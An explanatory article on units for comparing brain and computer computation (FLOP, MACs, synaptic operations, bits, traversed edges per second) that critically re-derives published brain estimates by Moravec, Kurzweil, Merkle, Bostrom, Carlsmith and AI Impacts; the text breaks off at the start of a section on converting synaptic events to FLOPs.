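# Units for comparing brain and machine computation: FLOP, multiply-accumulates, synaptic operations and bit-operations

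## The units and the brain quantities they are applied to

Comparisons of brain and machine computation express the work of a nervous system and a computer in a common unit. Forecasters use them to guess when computers will have enough power to do what people do, and engineers who design brain-inspired ("neuromorphic") chips use them to judge how efficient their hardware is. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, one step of arithmetic on numbers in a format much like scientific notation, but published figures also come in instructions, multiply-accumulates, synaptic operations and bits. There is no fixed conversion rate between these units, and it is easy to mistake a figure in one for a figure in another.

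Most estimates for the brain start from the synaptic event, which is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. Spikes are brief electrical pulses that neurons, the brain's signalling cells, send one another. A spike travels down the sending cell's axon, a long fibre that branches at its end, and each branch meets another cell at a junction called a synapse. The spike's arrival can release a chemical that slightly raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage, and if that voltage reaches a threshold, the receiving cell fires a spike. Modellers usually summarise the expected size of the voltage change in a single number, the synaptic weight.

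The same synaptic event can be counted in at least four units. In a simple model, it is one addition, because the synaptic weight is added to a running total that represents the receiving cell's voltage. Designers of machine-learning hardware count multiply-accumulates, each of which is a multiplication followed by an addition. A multiply-accumulate usually counts as two operations, so a single addition is half of one. On a neuromorphic chip, the event corresponds to one synaptic operation. The event can also be measured by its information content, in bits. Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites an estimate of at least 4.7 bits for the strength of each synapse, so each event reads out roughly five bits.

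Suppose a brain has 100 trillion (1e14) synaptic events per second. Depending on the unit, it performs 1e14 additions, 5e13 multiply-accumulates or 1e14 synaptic operations per second, or reads about 5e14 bits per second. A modeller who counts each event as a full multiply-accumulate, and each multiply-accumulate as two operations, gets 2e14 operations per second. The largest of these figures for the same brain is ten times the smallest.

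### What each unit counts

An operation is whatever step an analyst treats as basic when counting, whereas the more specific units fix that step. An analyst who counts additions of two numbers will report a very different total for the same machine than one who counts switches of single logic gates. Carlsmith, for instance, estimates that an 8-bit multiplication in ordinary digital circuits takes about 500 erasures of single bits, so one operation at one level is hundreds at the level below.

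| Unit | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | One addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two floating-point numbers | 2.5 × 0.3 is one FLOP |
| FLOP/s | FLOPs per second | A chip that does 1e14 such multiplications every second runs at 1e14 FLOP/s |
| Multiply-accumulate (MAC) | One multiplication plus the addition of its result to a running sum; usually two operations | total + (2.5 × 0.3) is one MAC |
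| Accumulate (AC) | One addition to a running sum, without a multiplication | total + 0.3 is one AC |
| Synaptic operation (SOP) | The work a spiking network or neuromorphic chip does when one spike reaches one connection | One spike from a neuron with 1,000 outgoing connections causes 1,000 SOPs |
| MIPS | Millions of computer instructions per second | A 1,000-MIPS processor executes a billion instructions per second, some of them additions and some of them memory fetches or jumps |
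| TOPS | Trillions of operations per second, most often on low-precision integers | A 100-TOPS chip does 1e14 operations per second, or 5e13 MACs |
| Bit-operation (BOP) | Arithmetic weighted by the width of the numbers, commonly the product of the two widths for a multiplication | Multiplying two 8-bit numbers costs 64 BOPs |

FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures its speed. A machine that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s for a day does about 8.6e19 FLOP. Estimates for the brain are nearly always speeds, while figures for training an AI model are nearly always amounts. Many writers distinguish the two only by a capital letter, using "FLOPS" for the speed and "FLOPs" for the plural of the amount.

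The synaptic operation is the least settled of these units. *SPEAR* (2025), a paper on shrinking spiking neural networks (networks whose units communicate in all-or-nothing spikes), multiplies each neuron's spike count by its number of outgoing connections and sums the products. *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023), a shared set of benchmarks for neuromorphic computing, uses three counts. The dense count includes every connection at every step, whether or not a signal arrives. The two effective counts leave out silent neurons and zero weights. One covers multiply-accumulates (MACs), where the incoming signal can take many values, and the other covers accumulates (ACs), where the signal is only a spike or no spike.

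Suppose 100 neurons each have 200 outgoing connections, all with nonzero weights, and each neuron fires 5 times in 50 time-steps. The *SPEAR* formula gives 100 × 5 × 200 = 100,000 synaptic operations, and so does the effective count of Yik and colleagues, who would label them all accumulates. The dense count is 100 × 200 × 50 = 1,000,000, ten times as many. *An energy-efficient spiking neural network with continuous learning for self-adaptive brain-machine interface* (2025) also tracks memory reads and writes under the heading of synaptic operations, on the ground that they often use more energy than the arithmetic does.

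### Floating-point and integer formats

A computer stores each number as a fixed-length string of bits, and the length of that string is the number's operand bit-width. A string of *n* bits can represent 2ⁿ different values, and the two families of format spread those values differently.

An integer format represents evenly spaced values. A signed eight-bit integer can hold only whole numbers from −128 to 127. To represent a fractional synaptic weight, a program stores an integer along with a scale factor. With a scale factor of 0.01, the integer 37 represents 0.37.

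A floating-point format uses some bits for the significant digits and others for an exponent. The standard 32-bit format uses one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits, which gives about seven decimal digits of precision and a maximum of roughly 3e38. Half precision, at 16 bits, gives about three decimal digits and a maximum of 65,504. The representable values are close together near zero and farther apart as they grow, which suits calculations that mix very large and very small quantities.

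A figure in FLOP/s does not specify how many bits wide the operations are, and a chip can usually do many more narrow operations per second than wide ones. Carlsmith supposes that 8 bits would be adequate for a synaptic event, then stops stating the width. His figures for synapses are therefore in 8-bit FLOPs, a quarter of the standard 32-bit width, and a reader who sees them quoted elsewhere has no way to tell.

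### How firm the brain figures are

These estimates commonly use five figures: about 86 billion neurons, 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second, the resulting 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second, and power consumption of about 20 watts. Some of these figures are much more precise than others.

The neuron count comes from a 2009 study of only four men, aged 50 to 71. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculated the uncertainty in their average. Dividing the standard deviation of 8.1 billion by the square root of four and multiplying by the appropriate statistical factor (3.182) gives a margin of 13 billion either way, which puts the average between 73 and 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count Goriely could find used the same technique on five women aged 71 to 84 and puts the average between 61 and 73 billion. The two ranges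 barely touch, and Goriely finds no clear explanation in age, sex or brain weight. This error is tolerable for computing purposes, because the nine brains range from about 62 to 95 billion neurons, less than a factor of two, and every other quantity in the calculation is less certain.

Synapses are harder to count, because they are visible only under an electron microscope and decay soon after death. Carlsmith's range of 1e14 to 1e15 comes from 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and roughly 100 billion neurons. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) allows a partly independent check for the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. It uses a density of 7e8 synapses per cubic millimetre and a volume of 475,000 cubic millimetres, which give 3.3e14 synapses. The density is fairly secure, since published values run from 6e8 to 8e8. The volume is less secure, since Lennie notes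 that a measurement of a single brain was about twice as large. This evidence points to the lower half of Carlsmith's range, though the cortex is only part of the brain.

Estimates differ most on the firing rate, and Lennie's paper has had great influence here. He calculated how many spikes the cortex's energy supply could support, rather than recording from neurons. Brain scans put glucose consumption in the resting cortex at about 0.40 micromoles per gram per minute. Each glucose molecule yields about 30 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, so a cortex of 475 grams uses 3.4e21 ATP molecules a minute. About half of that drives the pumps that move sodium and potassium ions back across cell membranes. Of the pumps' share, 1.3e21 molecules a minute keep neurons and their supporting cells at their resting voltage, which leaves 3.9e20 for spikes. Reversing the ion flows from one spike takes 2.2e9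 ATP molecules, so the cortex's roughly 19 billion neurons can fire at an average of 0.16 spikes per second each.

That number is less certain than its two digits suggest. The energy left for spikes is the small difference between two large quantities, so a modest error in either changes it a lot. One source of uncertainty in Lennie's supplement has a large effect on the rate, although he judges that none does. If the pumps take 40 percent of the cortex's ATP, the rate falls to 0.02; if they take 60 percent, it rises to 0.30. When he set several parameters at once to values that reduce the energy each spike uses and increase the energy available, he got 0.94.

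The upper limit on the average firing rate is more reliable. At an average of 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Even with the generous parameters, this would happen at 3.1 spikes per second. AI Impacts, a research group that works on AI forecasting, also concludes from the paper that cortical neurons probably do not average much more than one spike per second.

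The neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted tended to use average firing rates of 1 to 10 spikes per second, and recordings in living animals mostly fall between 0.01 and 10. Recordings have a known bias toward active neurons, which electrodes detect more easily than silent ones. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire. Carlsmith gives most weight to the energy argument and uses 0.1 to 1. If the true average were 10, his upper figure for synaptic events would rise tenfold. Several older estimates assumed 100, which individual neurons can reach in bursts but the brain could not sustain as an average.

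Multiplying 1e14 to 1e15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second gives 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second. Lennie's figures for the cortex give about 5e13 at his best estimate and about 3e14 at his generous one, both within that range. The multiplication assumes that neurons with many synapses fire as often, on average, as neurons with few. It also counts every spike that reaches a synapse, whether or not it has an effect. Lennie assumes that half of these spikes release no transmitter, so counting only successful transmissions would halve the total.

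The brain's power consumption of 20 watts is the most certain of the five figures. Lennie quotes a median glucose consumption of 77 milligrams per minute for the whole brain in young adults. Burning glucose releases about 2.8 million joules per mole, so this rate corresponds to almost exactly 20 watts. The total hardly changes with mental effort. It includes the energy used to maintain the tissue as well as to signal, and Lennie estimates that only about 13 percent of the cortex's energy is used for spikes.

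### Enough, simulated, or equivalent

Even with every figure settled, "how much computing does the brain do?" would still be three questions, and they need different counts.

One brain quantity is the amount of computing that is enough to match what the brain can do, by any method. Carlsmith estimates that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and that a requirement above 1e21 FLOP/s is unlikely (less than 10 percent). This kind of estimate can show that an amount of computing is enough, but it shows little about how much less would do, because the brain may perform a task wastefully by a computer's standards. For example, multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a vast number of synaptic events, while a computer does it in one operation.

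Another quantity is how much computing it takes to simulate the brain's mechanisms, which depends on how much detail the simulation includes. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces figures that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked out in 2008: 1e18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 1e22 for a detailed model of the cells' electrical behaviour, and 1e25 for a model that also includes their metabolism. Carlsmith reports Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 1e43 for tracking the random behaviour of single molecules. These figures don't contradict each other, because each is for a different simulation. *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives a range of 1e12 to 1e28 for published estimates, and much of that spread comes from people answering different questions.

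Simulations also tend to use a clock-driven count, which counts every synapse at every time-step, whereas an event-driven count counts a synapse only when a spike arrives. With one-millisecond steps, 1e14 to 1e15 synapses need 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second, compared with 1e13 to 1e15 events per second.

The number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain is the hardest of the three quantities to define, and the phrase appears most often in popular accounts. Carlsmith compares it to a question about bridges. Suppose a town has a steel bridge and someone wants to build another from bricks. By studying the steel bridge, they might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough. But if they ask how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to, there is no answer until they say in what respect, such as load, shape or building cost.

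Carlsmith sorts the possible meanings for the brain into four groups: the FLOP/s needed to perform the tasks by any means; the FLOP/s needed to perform them in a brain-like way; the FLOP/s needed by a system that some specified process of engineering or training could find; and looser analogies with computers. He also uses a test from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which is to apply a proposed definition to a machine whose speed is already known and see whether it gives that speed. Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, runs at about 1e14 FLOP/s. If "equivalent" means the FLOP/s needed to simulate a system at its lowest level, then the V100's figure is the FLOP/s needed to simulate every transistor, which is far above 1e14. A definition that overestimates a chip's speed in this way gives no reason to trust its estimate for a brain.

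### Why a shared convention cancels

For all three questions, people usually want a ratio, such as a chip having a tenth of what the brain needs or a cluster having a hundred times as much. If the brain's count is *B* and the machine's is *M*, a convention that multiplies both by a constant *k* leaves the ratio unchanged, because *kB*/*kM* = *B*/*M*. A convention therefore distorts the result only when it is applied differently to the brain and the machine.

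Suppose a model of the brain needs 1e14 MACs per second and a chip can do 5e13, so running the model takes two chips. If each MAC is counted as two operations, the figures become 2e14 and 1e14 operations per second, and the model still takes two chips. But if the brain's figure is in MACs and the chip's is in operations, as its data sheet probably gives it, both figures are 1e14 and one chip appears to be enough.

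A factor of two is small compared with the other uncertainties here, but mismatched counts can introduce much larger errors. With one-millisecond steps and the firing rates given above, dividing a clock-driven count for the brain by an event-driven count for a machine overstates the brain's relative computation by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If a comparison contains several mismatches, their factors multiply.

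The convention cancels exactly only if it multiplies both sides by the same number, as the choice between one and two operations per MAC does when both sides consist of MACs. Leaving out multiplications by zero changes the two sides by different amounts. Moving from clock-driven to event-driven counting divides the brain's total by at least 1,000. For conventional neural networks on ordinary chips, the saving is smaller. Carlsmith quotes the chip maker Cerebras as saying that 50 to 98 percent of multiplications are wasted on zeros, so leaving them out would divide the machine's total by 2 to 50. Applying the rule to both sides therefore still changes the ratio by a factor of at least 20. The new ratio is no less correct than the old one, but it compares only the useful work the two systems do, rather than everything they would do if they never skipped a step.

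## Finding out what an older estimate counted: instructions, calculations, bits and edges

To apply one convention to both sides of a comparison, a reader has to know what the brain figure counted, which the figure alone often doesn't show. Later writers often relabel older estimates as "operations" or FLOP/s without changing the number. Nearly all of these estimates are products of a few factors, so a reader can check one by writing the factors out. Most factors describe the brain, such as the number of synapses or the firing rate. One or two set how much computation to count for each event, and these determine the unit.

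### Moravec's instructions

In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) based the best-known estimate in instructions on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand the retina better than most of the brain, and robot-vision programs already did similar work. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals edges or movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection from a video image, so matching the whole retina takes about a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 1e14 instructions per second.

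The figure of 100 instructions is the only factor that converts biology into computing, and it comes from experience with real programs. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec later raised it to "a few hundred", but his estimate for the retina, "over 1,000 MIPS", hardly changed.

The factor of 100,000 is less well supported. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so its volume is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is then at least 30,000 times larger, and he seems to have rounded up to the next power of ten. Nine years earlier, Moravec (1989) used a factor of 10,000 in *After Life* and reached 1e13 instructions per second. Scaling by neurons instead of volume (100 billion in the brain, 100 million in the retina) gives a factor of 1,000 and a total of 1e12. The choice of scaling factor therefore changes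 the estimate by up to a factor of 100, even before any conversion from instructions to another unit.

Moravec estimated how much computing is enough to match the brain's abilities. He allowed each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

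Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, also rated machines in MIPS, giving each the rating of the smallest general-purpose computer that could imitate it. For example, Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million chess positions a second on special-purpose chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS. It never executed instructions at anything like that speed, and he put its general-purpose power at only 1,000 MIPS. Under the same rule, he rated people at less than a millionth of a MIPS for general-purpose calculation.

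A reader who finds "3 million MIPS" in a table of computers could therefore overestimate the machine's speed on any other program by a factor of 3,000. Moravec also used Deep Blue to check his brain figure of 100 million MIPS. Deep Blue's rating is a thirtieth of that, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This adds little support, because he had no separate estimate of that efficiency.

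### Converting MIPS to FLOPS

An instruction is a single command that a processor carries out, and many instructions do no arithmetic. Suppose a program multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the products. On a simple processor, each pair might take six instructions: two to fetch the numbers from memory, one to multiply them, one to add the product to the total, one to move to the next position, and one to jump back to the start of the loop. Only the multiplication and the addition count as FLOPs, so the six instructions perform two FLOPs. On many recent processors, a single "vector" instruction can multiply 16 pairs of 32-bit numbers and add the products to 16 running totals, for 32 FLOPs. Early machines without floating-point circuits needed many instructions for one FLOP.

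Since no fixed rate exists, Sandberg and Bostrom looked for an average one in 2008. They compared the MIPS ratings of computers with the same machines' highest measured floating-point speeds. The logarithms of the two had a correlation of 0.79, and floating-point speed grew as MIPS to the power of 0.89, slightly slower than in proportion. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, gives the fitted formula, where MFLOPS are millions of FLOP/s:

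MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

For Moravec's 100 million MIPS, the power term is about 1.3e7. Multiplying by 2.3 gives 3.0e7 MFLOPS, or 3.0e13 FLOP/s, about a third of the original number. Grace also found an error in the published formula, which has FLOPS on the left instead of MFLOPS. Applying it as printed would give 30 million FLOP/s for the brain, a millionth of the intended result.

The second digit of 3.0e13 is not meaningful. Sandberg and Bostrom preferred an exponent of 0.8 as the safe assumption, which lowers the result to about 6e12. They also thought the exponent could rise above 1 if designers concentrated on numerical work, and an exponent of exactly 1 gives 2.3e14. The ratio of FLOPS to MIPS varied at least a hundredfold between machines, and 100 million MIPS is far beyond the speed of the off-the-shelf computers in their fit. Grace judged the conversion precise enough to date the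 arrival of affordable hardware, because a tenfold error moved such a date by only about four years.

Even with more data, the formula would estimate the floating-point speed of a typical computer with a given MIPS rating, not the number of FLOPs in Moravec's programs. An edge detector that works entirely in integers executes no FLOPs, yet the formula would assign it millions. To find the arithmetic in his estimate, one would have to count the additions and multiplications among the 100 instructions per detection. Without that count, the conversion is best read as indicating the approximate class of computer.

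Converting older machines' ratings has the same problem. The economist William Nordhaus, who drew partly on Moravec's data, rated computers back to the nineteenth century in standardised operations per second. His formula for the rating combines memory size, word length and the times for addition and multiplication. Each standardised operation is equivalent to roughly 20 additions of 32-bit numbers, so reading it as a single addition would underrate every computer on his list by a factor of about 20.

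### Kurzweil's calculations

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, states his estimates in calculations per second, but the meaning of "calculation" changes from one estimate to the next. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2e16 calculations per second. His essay *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* gives the same 2e16 as "neuron connections per second". A calculation here is therefore one signal passing through one connection, or one synaptic event. The rate of 200 per second is far above the 0.1 to 1 spikes per second that the energy evidence supports. At those lower rates, the same 1e14 connections carry only 1e13 to 1e14 events per second.

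*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gives two figures, one of which is the 1e16 calculations per second that Kurzweil believed would be enough for "functional emulation of human intelligence", as Grace quotes him. He scaled up computer models of particular brain regions, such as those for hearing, which gave 1e14 to 1e15, and chose a higher figure to be cautious. A calculation in this estimate is a step in a working program, much closer to Moravec's instruction than to a synaptic event.

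Kurzweil's other figure, 1e19 calculations per second, is for a simulation detailed enough to copy a particular person's brain. It assumes about 1e16 synaptic events per second and allows 1,000 calculations for each, to capture the way incoming signals interact in a neuron's branches. His figure of 1e16 calculations per second is 1,000 times lower because it estimates what intelligence requires, not what copying a mind requires. Quoting either figure for the other purpose misreads him.

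In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he lowered his estimate to about 1e14 calculations per second. He supposed that the neocortex consists of 300 million "pattern recognizers", groups of neurons that each detect one pattern. Simulating each one would take about 3,000 calculations per cycle at 100 cycles a second, for a total of 9e13 calculations per second.

Kurzweil's figures thus span a factor of 100,000, though they appear to share a unit. Grace treats his 1e16 calculations per second as roughly 1e16 FLOPS. That is reasonable where a calculation means a step of arithmetic in a program, as it seems to in the 2005 and 2012 books. It is less safe for the 1999 figure, because how much computation it takes to simulate a synaptic event is a separate question.

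### Merkle's and Mead's synaptic operations

Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, thought that neither MIPS nor megaflops quite suited the brain, and proposed counting synapse operations. He multiplied about 1e15 synapses by about 10 impulses per second to get 1e16 operations per second. The engineer Carver Mead reached the same total in 1990 and described its units as complex operations. Both men counted synaptic events without judging how much arithmetic each event was worth, although Mead's word "complex" suggests that he thought it was more than one simple step.

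Merkle also worked from the retina, assuming that the output of each fibre requires about 100 "analog adds" (additions of continuously varying quantities) about 100 times a second. For a million fibres, that makes 1e10 additions per second, ten times Moravec's count of instructions, because Moravec assumed ten repetitions a second. Merkle then multiplied by 100 to 10,000, his estimate of the ratio of neurons in the brain to neurons in the retina, and got 1e12 to 1e14 additions per second. He noted that this agreed well with Moravec's own estimate, but the agreement is partly luck, because Merkle's lower scale factor offset his higher count for the retina. With Moravec's later scale factor of 100,000, he would have got 1e15.

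Merkle's most original estimate starts from energy. Many axons have a fatty sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, and a nerve impulse jumps from gap to gap. Each jump discharges and recharges the membrane, which acts as a capacitor. With a capacitance of 9e-13 farads and a voltage of 0.11 volts, the energy is ½ × 9e-13 × 0.11², or about 5e-15 joules. He allowed 10 of the brain's 25 watts for useful work, which is enough for at most 2e15 one-millimetre jumps per second.

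To convert jumps into synapse operations, he needed the distance between synapses. People can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, and each synapse takes about one millisecond, so the signal passes through at most 100 synapses. It travels roughly 100 millimetres, which suggests that there is one synapse per millimetre and that one jump equals one synapse operation.

The energy per jump is well founded, but this last step is weak because it counts only the synapses along a single path from the eye to the back of the brain. Each spike reaches thousands of synapses, only one of which lies on any given path, so the true number of synaptic events per millimetre must be much higher than one. The power allowance errs in the other direction, since Lennie's 13 percent for spikes would give them under 3 of the brain's 20 watts if the whole brain were like the cortex. Merkle concluded that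 the brain performs between 1e13 and 1e16 operations per second. That range combines additions, synaptic events and one-millimetre jumps, so no single conversion factor applies to all of it.

Secondary tables can add errors. AI Impacts reproduces a table of earlier estimates by Sandberg and Bostrom, but warns that it has not reviewed them and that some do not look credible. One entry, credited to Seitz, gives 2e12 synaptic operations per second for at least 50 billion neurons that have 20,000 synapses each and fire 40 times a second. Multiplying those numbers gives 4e16. The listed figure equals 50 billion times 40, which is the number of spikes per second before multiplying by the 20,000 synapses per neuron.

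Another entry in the table multiplies 1e11 neurons by 10,000 compartments (short segments of a cell) and by 1,200 floating-point operations, and lists the result as 1.2e18 FLOPS. The 1,200 operations cover only one millisecond of simulated activity, so the rate per second is 1.2e21.

### Bits per second

The bits in these estimates measure information, unlike bit-operations, which measure arithmetic. In *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), the mathematician John von Neumann assumed that each of 1e10 neurons receives about 14 yes-or-no signals a second, or 1.4e11 bits per second in total. He then multiplied by a lifetime of about 2e9 seconds to estimate the brain's memory at 2.8e20 bits. Sandberg and Bostrom's table lists only the memory figure, rounded to 1e20, so it doesn't show that the figure was derived from a rate. The rate is low partly because von Neumann counted signals per neuron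 and not per synapse.

Nuno Martins and colleagues (2012) made a much larger estimate of about 5.5e16 bits per second. This is the rate at which a fleet of tiny robots would have to transmit data to monitor every neuron in a living brain. They multiplied about 4.3e15 spike arrivals per second, across 2.4e14 synapses, by nearly 13 bits per arrival. The result is a communication requirement, so it doesn't depend on how much arithmetic the brain does with the data.

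Some writers have nevertheless converted bits into operations, two of them in opposite ways. In 1996 Robert Freitas, who writes on nanotechnology, divided 1e14 bits per second by 64, the number of bits in a standard double-precision number, which gives about 1.6e12 FLOP/s. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) multiplied his count of synaptic events by 5 bits per event and called the result "ops". He rounded it to 1e17, but his factors give 2.5e17.

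| Step | Freitas | Bostrom | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1e10 | 1e11 | 10 |
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 |
| Spikes per second | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Synaptic events per second | 1e14 | 5e16 | 500 |
| Bits per event | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Bits that make one operation | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| Operations per second | 1.6e12 | 2.5e17 | 160,000 |

Of the 160,000-fold gap between the two estimates, a factor of 500 comes from their figures for neurons, synapses and firing rates, and a factor of 320 (5 × 64) comes from how they treat the unit. Carlsmith judges that most of the spread among such estimates comes from synapse counts and firing rates. This is only narrowly true for this pair, since the biological figures account for 2.7 of the 5.2 powers of ten and the unit accounts for 2.5.

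The margin depends on whether the 5 bits are counted as part of the biology or part of the unit. Bostrom's number is a claim about how much information a signal carries, which is a fact about brains, but counting each bit as an operation is a convention. If the 5 moves to the biological side, that side contributes a factor of 2,500 and the unit only 64, so Carlsmith's judgement holds by a wider margin. The judgement holds by construction for estimates that count one operation per synaptic event, such as Merkle's main figure and Kurzweil's 1999 figure, because their units cannot differ. Estimates that use bits as an intermediate step need closer checking.

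Neither conversion gives a count of FLOPs. Freitas's division treats 64 one-bit signals as one double-precision operation. Those signals arrive at 64 different synapses, so even the simplest model needs 64 additions, one for each synapse's weight. His 1e14 events per second therefore need at least as many additions, and dividing by 64 greatly understates the requirement. Bostrom's multiplication allows five operations per event, which is moderate for a simple model. The number of bits in a signal doesn't justify that figure, though, because adding a weight takes one addition whether the weight has 5 bits or 8.

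With one addition per event, the two estimates become 1e14 and 5e16, which differ by the biological factor of 500. Replacing both firing rates with 0.1 to 1 spikes per second lowers them to 1e12 to 1e13 and 5e13 to 5e14. The remaining factor of 50 comes from the synapse counts, which are 1e13 for Freitas and 5e14 for Bostrom. Bostrom's count is within Carlsmith's range of 1e14 to 1e15, and Freitas's is a tenth of that range's lower end. Freitas's original total of 1e14 events looks reasonable only because his low synapse count and high firing rate cancel out.

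Bostrom's essay also shows how a figure can lose its unit when another source cites it. He cites Moravec's 1e14 instructions per second as "10^14 ops" and compares it with the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which he puts at 1.5 trillion "ops". That rating came from floating-point arithmetic. Within a few paragraphs, "ops" therefore means instructions, bits and FLOPs, and the dates he derives from the comparison depend on all three being equal.

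### Edges per second

AI Impacts proposed using traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures communication instead of arithmetic. In a large computer, moving data between processors and memory often takes more time than calculating with it. The TEPS benchmark tests this data movement by having a computer search a huge random network of points and links, and the score is the number of links ("edges") the computer follows each second. A brain can't run the benchmark, but it is a network whose links are synapses, so a spike follows a link each time it reaches a synapse.

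AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* multiplies 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second and arrives at 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 traversed edges per second (TEPS). Each traversed edge in this estimate is a synaptic event. The advantage of using TEPS is that computers are also scored in it. The highest score in November 2014 was 2.3e13 TEPS, achieved by Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. That is just above the low end of the brain's estimated range.

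The direct comparison assumes that the brain can be compared with benchmark networks, although these average 32 links per point and the brain has roughly 3,600 to 6,400 per neuron. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little, because the time the benchmark's search takes depends mainly on the total number of links. A spike's exact timing might also let it carry more information than a step in the benchmark, but one author expects that to change the result by less than a factor of two. The count leaves out all communication inside neurons.

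To convert TEPS to FLOPS, AI Impacts used eight supercomputers with known scores on both measures. The machines achieved between one and two billion TEPS (GTEPS) for every trillion FLOPS (TFLOPS), with a median of 1.9 and a mean of 1.7. Dividing the brain's TEPS range by the median ratio gives 9e15 to 3.4e17 FLOPS, and using the mean would raise both ends by about a tenth.

This step assumes that brains have the same balance of communication and arithmetic as supercomputers, which AI Impacts says it has not investigated. At 1.9 GTEPS per TFLOPS, the machines can do about 530 FLOPs in the time they take to follow one link. Converting the brain's TEPS at that rate counts each synaptic event as about 530 FLOPs, although nothing in the calculation describes what a synapse does. Carlsmith himself allows only 1 to 100 FLOPs for such an event.

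The machines' ratio of FLOPS to TEPS is probably a poor guide to the brain's. Manufacturers have long competed on floating-point speed, which John Gustafson of Intel, an engineer whom AI Impacts cites, considered almost irrelevant to how fast most programs run. If the supercomputers had far more arithmetic capacity than they could use in a network search, their ratio reflects that spare capacity. A design with half as many arithmetic circuits and the same wiring would have halved the estimate of the brain's FLOPS without changing the TEPS range, which is a good reason to leave the estimate in TEPS.

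The estimates above differ in how much work it takes to state them in FLOP/s:

| Estimate | Native unit | Hidden assumption | Can it be converted to FLOP/s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1998), 1e14 | Instructions per second | All brain tissue needs as many instructions per unit of volume as the retina | Loosely, to between 6e12 and 2e14 |
| Kurzweil (1999), 2e16 | Calculations per second, each one signal at one connection | Every connection carries 200 signals a second | Yes, after choosing a cost per synaptic event |
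| Kurzweil (2005), 1e16 | Calculations per second, as steps in a program | The whole brain resembles the few regions with working models | Roughly one for one |
| Kurzweil (2005), 1e19 | Calculations per second, as steps in a simulation | Each synaptic event needs 1,000 calculations | Roughly one for one |
| Kurzweil (2012), 1e14 | Calculations per second, as steps in a simulation | The neocortex consists of 300 million similar units | Roughly one for one |
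| Merkle (1989) and Mead (1990), 1e16 | Synaptic events per second | Synapses receive about 10 spikes a second on average | Yes, after choosing a cost per synaptic event |
| Merkle, from the retina, 1e12 to 1e14 | Analog additions per second | Neurons elsewhere do as much as those in the retina | Yes, one for one |
| Merkle, from energy, 2e15 | One-millimetre jumps of an impulse per second | An impulse meets one synapse per millimetre | No, without a better figure for synapse spacing |
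| Von Neumann (1958), 1.4e11 | Bits per second | Each neuron receives 14 yes-or-no signals a second | No, because it leaves out the number of synapses |
| Freitas (1996), 1e14 | Bits per second | Each synaptic event carries one bit | Only by returning to his 1e14 events |
| Bostrom (1998), 2.5e17 | Bits per second, labelled "ops" | Each bit is one operation | Only by returning to his 5e16 events |
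| Martins and colleagues (2012), 5.5e16 | Bits per second | Each synaptic event carries nearly 13 bits | Only by returning to their 4.3e15 events |
| AI Impacts, 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 | Traversed edges per second | Following a link in a computer matches a spike reaching a synapse | Only if brains share the supercomputers' ratio |

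## Converting synaptic events into floating-point operations

Merkle's 1e16 and Kurzweil's 1999 figure of 2e16 are counts of synaptic events, so anyone who wants them in FLOP/s has to decide how much arithmetic an event is worth. Neurons also do work of their own when they combine their inputs and fire. A full estimate therefore has two terms:

FLOP/s = (synaptic events per second × FLOPs per event) + (neurons × FLOP/s per neuron)

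Published figures range from 1 FLOP per synaptic event to the 1,000 calculations in Kurzweil's 2005 estimate, and from about 100 to roughly 10 trillion FLOP/s per neuron. Some of this spread reflects disagreement about how brains work, and some comes only from how operations are counted. Two figures differ only in counting if programs written to match each one would produce the same spikes at the same times. Otherwise, only evidence about real neurons can settle which figure is right.

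### An addition or a multiply-accumulate

The simplest model only adds the synaptic weight to a running total, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith uses this as his low figure.

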